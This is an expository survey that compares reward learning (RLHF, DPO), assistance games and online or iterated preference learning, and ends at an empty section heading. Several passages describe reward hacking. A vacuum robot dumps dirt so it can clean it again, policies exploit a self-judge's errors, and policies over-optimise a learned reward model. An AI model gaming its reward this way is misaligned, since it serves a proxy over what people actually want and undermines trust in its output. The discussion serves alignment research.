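# Online and iterated preference learning compared with reward learning and assistance

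## Reward learning and assistance

Preference learning methods train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn large language models, which at first only continue text, into chat assistants. RLHF usually relies on reward learning, in which a developer first fits a model of what people prefer and then trains the assistant to score well on that model. In the assistance paradigm, a single system works alongside a person without knowing exactly what the person wants, and learns this while helping. Online and iterated preference learning, in which developers repeatedly collect feedback and update the model, lies somewhere between the two.

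Both approaches respond to the difficulty people have in writing down a reward. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a system's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, to collect more of a numerical reward that somebody has to supply. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, for ever. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explained on the podcast TalkRL that such errors are hard to avoid because a hand-written reward function has to be right in every situation that could arise, and no designer has checked them all. Asking people about particular cases demands much less of them.

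### From comparisons to a policy

In reward learning, a person usually gives feedback by comparing two options. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. For language models, a person called a rater compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one for use in training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The rater need not be the user, the person the finished system will help.

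To learn from these choices, developers need a link between something they cannot see (how good a response is) and something they can (which response the rater picked). The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

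where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing. The formula also has no symbol for the person who chooses. Where two raters want different things, the model can only treat their disagreement as noise around a single scale.

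A reward model is a neural network $r_\phi$ that estimates these scores. Developers often build it from the language model itself, with an extra layer that outputs one number, and fit it to a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of comparisons by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss is small when the network scores the preferred response clearly higher. Minimizing this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, which produces one best-fitting reward function rather than a belief, meaning a probability distribution over what the person may want.

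The next step is to train the language model, now in the role of the policy $\pi$, to produce responses with high scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term rewards high scores. The second subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this step. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of response. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the scores are accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring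 answers. Developers usually optimise this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It starts from a known solution: for any reward function $r$, the best policy under the KL penalty is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

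where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training thus reweights the responses that the reference model already gives. Suppose that one response scores 0.2 higher than another. With $\beta=1$ its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 1.2, and with $\beta=0.1$ by a factor of about 7.4. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But one can solve the equation for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Since that formula uses only the difference between two scores, $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

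$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w-h_l)\big)\big],\qquad h_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of the preferred and the rejected response. Minimising the loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to the reference model and lowers that of rejected ones. The corrections are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

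These methods are now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training of language models into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF dominates preference fine-tuning, where it mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Lambert also stresses that the reward signal is at best a proxy for what people want, so a policy can over-optimise it.

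Two-phase reward learning first learns a reward function from human feedback, then optimises a policy for it with no further feedback. RLHF on a fixed set of comparisons is the clearest example. DPO merges the two computations into one, but with a fixed dataset, all the comparisons are still collected before training begins. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations instead of comparisons, usually follows the same two phases.

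A two-phase system can in principle carry uncertainty into its second phase by passing on a distribution over reward functions, but the benefit is limited. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once a system acts alone and will learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise the average reward function under its belief. If it assigns a 51% probability to its user wanting an apple pie and 49% to her wanting cherry, and either mistake would be equally bad, it bakes the apple pie exactly as it would if it were certain. A designer can instead have it optimise the worst case or a low percentile, as Shah pointed out on TalkRL. Uncertainty then makes the system more careful, but still gives it no reason to ask the user what she wants.

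### Assistance games

An assistance game is a cooperative game in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It consists of

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ that the world can be in;
- two sets of actions, $\mathcal{A}^{H}$ for the human and $\mathcal{A}^{R}$ for the assistant (the "robot");
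- a rule $T$ that gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, and a reward $R(s,a^{H},a^{R};\theta)$ that both players receive;
- a prior $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ over the first state and the parameter, known to both;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ that says how much later rewards count.

Here and from now on, $\theta$ is the hidden parameter that encodes the person's goal and has nothing to do with network weights. At the start, chance draws a first state and a value of $\theta$. The human sees $\theta$ and the assistant does not. Both then act at every step, see each other's actions and collect the same reward. The aim is a pair of policies with the highest expected total,

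$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}R(s_t,a^{H}_t,a^{R}_t;\theta)\Big],$$

in which the upper limit $T$ is the number of steps. Nothing in this expression rewards teaching or learning as such. If the human teaches or the assistant asks, it is because doing so raises the shared total.

A game has two decision makers, which makes it hard to solve. The usual simplification is to fix a model of the human, $\pi_H(a^{H}\mid s,\theta)$, which gives the probability of each human action for each possible goal. The human then becomes part of the assistant's surroundings. What remains is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which one agent acts without seeing the full state. The unseen part is $\theta$, and the human's actions are clues to it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit this equivalence to Shah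 and colleagues. After each human action, Bayes' rule revises the assistant's belief $b$:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\;\propto\;b_t(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^{H}_t\mid s_t,\theta).$$

Suppose an assistant initially considers a person equally likely to want each of three pie fillings. If she reaches for the apples with probability 0.8 when she wants apple pie, and with probability 0.1 when she wants either of the others, then seeing her reach for them raises the assistant's probability that she wants apple pie from one third to 0.8. The assistant's policy maps the current state and its belief about what she wants to an action. Because the policy maximises total reward over all remaining steps, it accounts for how that belief may change later.

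A fixed human model describes a person who reacts to the state of the world, including the assistant's changes to it, but does not adjust to how the assistant learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why a real person would adjust. A woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples whenever $\theta$ is below one half. When $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00. But the robot responds to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of both, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items and gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the optimal pair of policies, she makes one of each for every $\theta$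 between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth exactly as much to her as 51 of each item.

The same authors tested the idea on a grid, where a simulated person first steered a robot and the robot then acted alone. A demonstrator who only maximised reward went to the best spot and stayed there, while one who took the robot's learning into account also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after the second kind of demonstration. Both players were programs, so the experiment shows that people have an incentive to teach, but not that they act on it.

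Solving for both players at once takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this problem also reduces to a POMDP, in which the assistant needs to remember only its belief about $\theta$. However, a plan for the human has to specify an action for every value of $\theta$ she might have, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes that exponential factor by exploiting the human's full information, but the resulting problem is still a POMDP and therefore hard to solve. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, experiments used around ten possible goals or fewer until their own work on building in Minecraft scaled the method up.

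### The case for assistance

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) makes the fullest case for preferring assistance. On TalkRL, Shah explained that reward learning has one module that works out what the person wants and another that acts on the result, while assistance uses a single module for both. He attributed the benefits of assistance to this integration, which allows plans to depend on what the assistant expects to learn later.

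His main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistive robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and then finish the pie. A two-phase system cannot express this plan because it cannot ask questions in its acting phase. It can either guess the filling now or wait until Alice returns before starting the pie.

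The second advantage is being able to judge which questions are worth asking. Reward learning can also include questions, but a module that only estimates the reward function cannot predict which parts of it will matter. Shah imagines a household robot that first asks its owner when she likes to have dinner, which is sensible, then what colour she would paint the house, and finally where she would want to hide if aliens landed. All three answers bear on her reward function, but a system that also plans its own actions can predict that the last will probably never matter and postpone that question until an alien landing looks likely.

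Third, the assistant can learn from people's actions as well as their answers. When a person starts to gather ingredients, an assistive robot can infer that they are making a pie and fetch the mixing bowl. A reward learning system could infer the same thing by watching one whole session and then help in the next, whereas the assistant learns and helps within a single episode, meaning one complete task or conversation with one user.

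Shah thinks that alternating between the two modules, with ten steps of learning, ten of acting, and so on, does not work because the modules still do not communicate. Shah and colleagues call this scheme interactive reward learning, and they discussed it because people kept proposing it. In the pie example, a planner that treats its current estimate as final has no reason to stop at the crust, even if a learning turn is due in ten steps. Repeated rounds of preference learning closely resemble this scheme, so the objection applies directly to them.

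The paper compares ideal agents, each optimal for its own formal problem, and does not address how to build them. Its argument therefore concerns which behaviour is desirable and leaves open which training method produces it. Shah also distinguishes how developers train a system from what the trained system does. He says that learning from human feedback could produce a system that behaves as assistance prescribes, or one that behaves like a reward learner.

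The other qualification is that assistance depends on the model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on the true reward and not on a rater's approval. But the assistant can only infer that reward from behaviour, and they accept that an assistant with a poor model of how people communicate could do badly with real users. The standard definition also assumes that the person knows $\theta$ and that $\theta$ never changes. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, point out that inferring preferences from choices can fail when people are still learning what they want.

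Formally, two-phase reward learning is an assistance game in which the first phase is only for communicating about $\theta$, and the assistant then acts without hearing from the person again.

### Four properties of assistance

Removing those restrictions gives an assistant four properties that a two-phase reward learner lacks. Methods that collect feedback repeatedly may have only some of these properties.

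1. Learning continues after acting begins. The time scale matters, because a system may learn from one message to the next within an episode or only between rounds, a round being one cycle of sampling responses, collecting feedback on them and updating the model.

2. Uncertainty about this user's goal lasts through the episode and changes the assistant's actions. Making the crust and leaving the filling open is such a change. A spread of opinion among raters is a different thing, and so is doubt that makes no difference to what the system does.

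3. The assistant seeks information for its worth to the task. Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer, is the wrong measure for this. If Alice's three fillings are equally likely, her answer carries about 1.6 bits, while the choice among eight equally likely hiding places from aliens carries 3. What counts is the value of information, the expected improvement in task reward from acting after an answer instead of before it. If the right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, asking about the filling raises the expected reward from one third to 1. Asking about the hiding place adds nothing.

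4. The assistant's model treats the person as a participant who responds to it. In the weaker form, the person reacts to what the assistant has done, as when she corrects a mistake. In the stronger form she also adapts to how it learns, like the woman who made one paperclip and one staple because she knew that the robot was watching.

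## What "online" and "iterated" mean

Online and iterated methods seem to offer the first of these properties, learning that continues after acting begins. How far they do so depends on the meaning of "online", which researchers use for three practices. The first is on-policy sampling, in which a developer draws training responses from the current policy. The second is collecting fresh labels, in which somebody judges new responses during training. The third is continuing to train a released product on what its users do. A developer can sample on-policy without collecting fresh labels, and can collect fresh labels without releasing a product.

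### Training against a frozen reward model

In standard RLHF, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains against it, but the policy writes new responses for it to score at every step. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, classify this as online learning, because the responses come from the current policy and their definition accepts a reward model as a source of feedback. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, classify the same procedure as offline, because no human gives feedback after the reward model is trained. Xiong and colleagues' definition is more useful for a comparison with assistance, because the point of learning in assistance is to find out what a person wants.

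Suppose raters have compared 10,000 pairs of summaries, none of which contained a bulleted list. During training, the policy starts to write bulleted lists. The reward model can score them only by extrapolating from the summaries it was trained on. Scoring a million more samples from the policy still gives the developer no evidence about whether people like bulleted lists.

The general argument uses a result from information theory. People with goals $\theta$ produce a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of comparisons, the developer computes a reward model $r_\phi$ from $\mathcal{D}$, and training computes a policy $\pi$ from $r_\phi$. Leaving aside what the pretrained model already contained, the data processing inequality gives

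$$I(\theta;\pi)\;\le\;I(\theta;r_\phi)\;\le\;I(\theta;\mathcal{D}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Each step can lose information about $\theta$ and none can add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use this argument to pose a puzzle, since training against a reward model usually works better than fitting the policy directly to the same comparisons. They prove that the two should reach the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions.

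Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. In that case, a good judge is easier to learn from a given set of comparisons than a good policy, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are best according to some fairly simple judge. They found evidence against several rival explanations but do not claim to have ruled them out completely. On their account, on-policy sampling helps a policy make better use of the comparisons people have already made.

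### Offline, periodic and online RLHF

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares three versions of RLHF. Each version started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and received prompts in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt.

| | Offline | Periodic | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the responses to compare | Initial policy | Policy from the previous round | Current policy |
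| Comparisons between updates | All of them | 25,600 (400 batches) | 64 (one batch) |
| Data for the reward model | The whole dataset | All comparisons so far | The newest batch |
| Starting point of the reward model | Initial weights | Initial weights, every round | Current weights |
| Starting point of the policy | Initial weights | Initial weights, every round | Current weights |

Offline RLHF is the two-phase method. All the pairs for labelling come from the initial policy, and the second phase is the hard case described above.

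Periodic RLHF repeats the whole offline procedure. After each round, the developer keeps the comparisons but retrains the reward model and the policy from their initial weights. The previous policy matters only because it wrote the responses for the newest comparisons. Shorter rounds work better, according to Asghari and colleagues, but every round requires two full training runs. With 200,000 prompts and 400 batches per round, there are just under eight rounds.

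Online RLHF avoids this by adjusting both models a little after every batch. For each of 64 prompts, the current policy writes sixteen responses, and the algorithm sends two random ones to the labeller. The reward model takes one training step to better match the 64 labels. The policy then trains on two pairs of responses per prompt, the labelled pair and the pair with the highest and lowest estimated scores. It sees each pair in both orders, which makes four ordered pairs. The same update includes four ordered pairs for each of another 64 prompts that the labeller never sees, and the reward model ranks these. So the labeller has seen only about a quarter of the pairs in each update, and the rest rely on the reward model's estimates.

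For each ordered pair, the policy raises or lowers the probability of the first response in proportion to

$$p-\tfrac12+\epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer it. If $p$ is 0.73 and $\epsilon$ is zero, the better response gets a push of 0.23 upwards and the other an equal push downwards. The small positive constant $\epsilon$ tilts this balance upwards. Asghari and colleagues added it because earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, and they found that it prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. A penalty also holds the policy near a running average of its own recent weights.

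All three versions used a simulated labeller, a larger reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It converted two scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and then drew a random choice. The experiment therefore measures how quickly each algorithm recovers a fixed set of preferences. Each batch would add new information about people only in real use, where they would replace the simulator.

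### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO is direct preference optimisation repeated over rounds, each using comparisons of responses from the latest policy. The term applies whether a model or human raters compare the responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trace it to a 2023 method in which a fixed reward model supplied all the labels. In the version that Xiong and colleagues analyse, human raters supply new labels in every round. Let $\pi_0$ be the initial policy and $\mathcal{D}_0$ an existing set of comparisons, which may be empty. Round $t$ has four steps.

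1. Pool all comparisons collected so far, $\mathcal{D}_0\cup\dots\cup\mathcal{D}_{t-1}$.
2. Find the policy $\pi_t$ that minimises the DPO loss on the pool, with $\pi_0$ as the reference policy.

3. Choose a second policy $\pi'_t$ as a partner for $\pi_t$.
4. Draw new prompts, take one response from $\pi_t$ and one from $\pi'_t$ for each, ask raters to compare them, and store the results as $\mathcal{D}_t$.

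After the last round, the developer keeps whichever $\pi_t$ does best on a validation set.

The loss compares every policy with $\pi_0$, however many rounds have passed. Xiong and colleagues contrast this with a related method that uses the previous round's policy as the reference. If every round learned the same scores and $\beta=0.1$, a fixed reference would multiply the odds of a response over one that scores 0.2 lower by 7.4 in total. A moving reference would multiply them by 7.4 in every round, or by about 400 after three rounds. The total drift has no limit even though each step looks small, so the scores come to dominate the policy.

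According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic's early work on Claude and Meta's Llama 2 project both typically repeated RLHF about once a week, using labels from crowdworkers who talked to the newest model. Llama 2 started from 1.5 million openly available comparisons and added about 1.4 million new ones. In both projects, the fresh labels came from raters rather than users of a released product. In their main experiment, Xiong and colleagues replaced human raters with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 25,000 comparisons at the start and another 52,000 over three rounds.

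Step 3 uses a partner policy because two samples from one policy are often too similar for a comparison to reveal much. The comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so whatever the responses have in common cancels out. If both recommend the same restaurant in the same tone, the choice is close to a coin toss, and the developer learns nothing about the restaurant or the tone.

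Xiong and colleagues therefore use the two policies for different purposes. The main policy is the best current guess at what raters want. The partner, which they call the enhancer, only has to make the comparison informative, and its responses can be worse because nobody will deploy it. If the initial data already have good coverage, meaning they include the kinds of response a better policy would give, the initial policy can serve as the partner. Otherwise, they recommend, based on their theory, a partner that differs from the main policy where the reward estimate is most uncertain.

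That uncertainty is hard to compute for a neural network, so developers use simpler substitutes. The Claude project paired models saved at different points in training. Llama 2 also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Another option is to use best-of-$n$ sampling as the partner, where the main policy writes $n$ responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This partner's KL divergence from the main policy is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for $n=8$, so it stays close to the main policy while giving better responses.

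The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classifies iterative DPO as on-policy, but this is only partly true of the version with a partner and a pool. Only one response in each new pair is certain to come from the main policy, that policy changes during the next round of training, and the pool still contains everything older policies generated.

### Preferences without a single score

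Both RLHF and DPO assume that raters' choices reflect some score $r(x,y)$, but a group's choices may not fit any such score. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model scores all three responses equally.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, drop the score. They assume only a function $P(x,y,y')$ that gives the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. Without scores there may be no best response, so they look for a policy that holds its own against every rival. In formal terms, it is the policy $\pi$ that solves

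$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}\big[P(x,y,y')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

with $y$ drawn from $\pi$ and $y'$ from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. In the example with three raters, and with no KL penalty, it gives each response with probability one third. Whichever response a rival chooses, this policy wins half the time.

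The practical algorithm has a loop inside a loop. In each round, the developer trains a preference model on all the labels so far. This is a language model that takes two responses together and predicts which one a rater would pick. The developer then resets the policy to $\pi_0$ and trains it by self-play. The policy generates pairs of responses, the preference model picks the winner of each pair, and a squared loss pushes the log-odds between winner and loser towards a fixed gap. This method, self-play IPO, comes from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation*. For each prompt in the next set of labels, the trained policy generates one response, and the other is the best of four samples, chosen by a knockout tournament.

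Ye and colleagues support the change partly by noting that Bradley–Terry reward models predict human choices with only about 70% accuracy. But Xiong and colleagues cite a similar rate of agreement between human raters, which weakens this evidence. Much of the error may come from ordinary disagreement, which a more flexible model cannot predict either. With the general preference model, as with iterative DPO, new judgements still affect the policy only at the next round.

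### Where the labels come from

In all of these algorithms, the rater can be a person or a model. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so much published work on online preference learning uses models. Guo and colleagues call their version online AI feedback. At each training step, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a language model annotator picks the better one, and a DPO step updates the policy on that preference. The annotator scores each pair in both orders, and the algorithm averages the scores, because language models tend to favour a response based on its position. In most of the experiments, the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and the annotator was a large one.

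Guo and colleagues prefer labels from a large language model to labels from a reward model, because developers seldom retrain the reward model as the policy's responses become less like those in its training data. A large language model is trained on a much broader range of text. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asks the annotator for a numerical reward instead of a choice between two responses. It reports that these rewards agree with human judgements more often than AI preferences do.

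In self-rewarding training, the model grades its own responses, so it doesn't need a separate annotator. Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good responses and 1,630 examples of how to grade responses, selected so that the grades agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and gave each response three scores out of five. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for DPO. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. Each round started from the previous model's weights, whereas periodic RLHF returns to the initial weights.

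### Whether a fixed model can tell the policy anything new

These sources differ in whether their labels respond to changes in what people want. If what people want changed overnight, labels from human raters would start to change the next morning. Labels from a frozen reward model, or from a language model with fixed weights and instructions, would stay the same. Once the annotator and its instructions are fixed, its labels depend only on the responses and chance, not on what people currently want.

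A large language model used as an annotator can still teach a smaller policy about human wishes it has not yet learned, because the larger model was trained on a great deal of human writing and usually had its own preference training. This information is new to the policy, but people supplied it before the rounds began. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* questions how much the rounds themselves contribute. It attributes the gains of the reinforcement learning step almost entirely to the common practice of taking the initial demonstrations from a weaker model than the one that gives the feedback.

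Developers can also add new preferences by rewriting the annotator's instructions. When Guo and colleagues asked the annotator to prefer helpful and short responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 90, and with "very short" it fell to about 40. With ordinary RLHF, the same change would have required new comparisons and a new reward model. Here, the researchers supplied the new information in the instruction, and the annotator applied it to thousands of responses.

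Self-rewarding removes even the annotator's outside knowledge, because the model judges its own responses. Yuan and colleagues found that the model got better at both writing and judging over the rounds. Since no human judgements were added after the seed data, the most likely explanation is that training made the model apply its existing knowledge more consistently. They suggest something similar, because the model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and they expect the effect to level off. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model grade its own grading. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains why: when the judge stops improving, its feedback stops helping, and the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors.

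*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which a response's reward is simply its log-probability under the current policy. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the current policy as the reference, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A policy that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% moves to 69% and 31% after one round, and to 84% and 16% after two. Each round improves the policy if the more likely answer is the better one but makes it worse if people prefer the other answer, and nothing in the procedure can show which is happening.

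A mixed arrangement uses easily obtained labels for most of the training and occasional judgements from a better source. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the policy trains against a proxy reward model that receives written comments from an expert. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment research and also serves as the proxy, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for the expert. If the expert were human, only the comments would add new information about what the expert wants, however many responses the proxy scored in between.

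### How soon a new judgement counts

When people supply the labels, all the repeated methods have property 1 in a weak form, but they differ in how long a judgement takes to affect behaviour. The delay is at most 64 comparisons in online RLHF and up to 25,600 in the periodic version, and it would be about 17,000 in the three-round experiment by Xiong and colleagues. When a fixed model supplies the labels, the policy keeps changing but stops learning about people, so these variants lack property 1 however often they update.

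Even the shortest of these waits is longer than an episode. Xiong and colleagues treat a prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action that ends the interaction. Asghari and colleagues use a different prompt each time in their experiments, so a judgement about one response can only affect responses to other prompts. They leave multi-turn conversations to future work. A baker trained this way would serve Alice two slices, note which one she preferred and use her answer for later customers' pies.

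Learning from users after release would make it more likely that the person giving feedback is also the person being helped. Guo and colleagues consider replacing their annotator with real users, either as a group or individually. In their experiments, the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps of 128 examples each. That is about 256,000 examples, far more than any one user could provide.

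## What further rounds of feedback gain

Feedback can be valuable even if it affects the policy only in the next round, because it can correct mistakes that earlier comparisons could not have revealed. A reward model learns from one policy's responses. Training against the reward model then changes the policy's responses, and further rounds collect labels on the new ones.

### Where a learned reward fails

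A reward model is least reliable on the responses that training pushes the policy towards, partly because it has little data on them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the initial model mostly writes mediocre responses, so the reward model is trained on few excellent ones and its highest scores match people's preferences poorly.

Selecting for high scores makes this worse. Suppose a reward model scores 100 responses that raters would like equally well, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, or about 3.9 points with 10,000 responses. Training favors high scores, so it reinforces overrated responses along with good ones.

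Training against a fixed reward model often leads to over-optimisation. The model's scores almost always rise, but according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), people's real preference for the responses rises only for a while and then often falls. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) observed this divergence with human labels at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained one reward model on each half of their comparison data and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores.

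The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates, but it also keeps the policy away from better responses. Fresh labels correct the overrating itself, because a policy that has drifted writes many overrated responses, raters reject them, and the next reward model scores them lower.

### How a rare response becomes common

Suppose that a good kind of response has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy, and that its true score is 2 points above that of everything else. A sample of 20,000 responses will contain about 20 of this kind. If the reward model learns the advantage from them, then with $\beta=0.5$ training multiplies their weight by $e^{2/0.5}=e^4$, or about 55. Their new probability is

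$$\frac{0.001\,e^{4}}{0.001\,e^{4}+0.999}\approx 0.052,$$

so the next 20,000 samples will contain about 1,000 of them.

The extra examples matter because 20 give only a rough estimate. A response with a 2-point lead wins 88% of its comparisons. If raters compare each of the 20 with an ordinary response, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 0.7. With $\beta=0.5$, an error of that size puts the response's weight off by a factor of four. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.1, and an error of that size puts the weight off by a factor of only 1.2.

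The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If the reward model overrates a worthless kind of response by 2 points, training raises its share from 0.1% to 5%. Raters then see about 1,000 examples of the mistake, up from about 20 in the first round.

If the good response has an initial probability of one in a million, a round of 20,000 samples has about a 2% chance of including it. Unless it appears, or the reward model generalises from something similar, there is no reason to expect training to make it more likely. The next round then starts from much the same odds, and a developer who keeps sampling from the current policy would wait about 50 rounds on average for one example. Further rounds of passive sampling therefore amplify only what the policy already does occasionally.

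Theorists express this through coverage. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, measure how well the reference policy covers the best policy $\pi^*$ by the ratio

$$C^{\pi^*}=\sup_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A low value means good coverage, and in the first example the value is about 52. All-policy coverage is a much stricter condition because it requires the ratio to be low for every policy that training might consider. A cautious learner doesn't need all-policy coverage. It lowers each score in proportion to the score's uncertainty, so poorly covered responses no longer score highly.

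With such a learner and good coverage of the best policy, the shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks as $1/n$ in the number of comparisons $n$, up to logarithmic factors. Xiong and colleagues had earlier proved a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Guarantees for online learning limit regret, the total shortfall over all $T$ steps of training. Xiong and colleagues proved a limit that grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and Wu and colleagues improved it to $\log T$. Dividing by $T$ gives average shortfalls of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ and $1/T$, the same rates as for offline learning. In this theory, learning from repeated feedback is no faster than learning from a fixed dataset with good coverage, but the developer does not need such a dataset at the start, provided that one of the two policies that write responses deliberately explores.

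These guarantees apply to the objective with the KL penalty, which puts little value on rare responses. In the one-in-a-million case, $C^{\pi^*}$ is only about 55, because the best policy under the penalty would give the response 0.005% of the time. Missing the response therefore barely lowers this objective, although a user who would have liked it better by 2 points loses far more.

### Experiments with fresh labels

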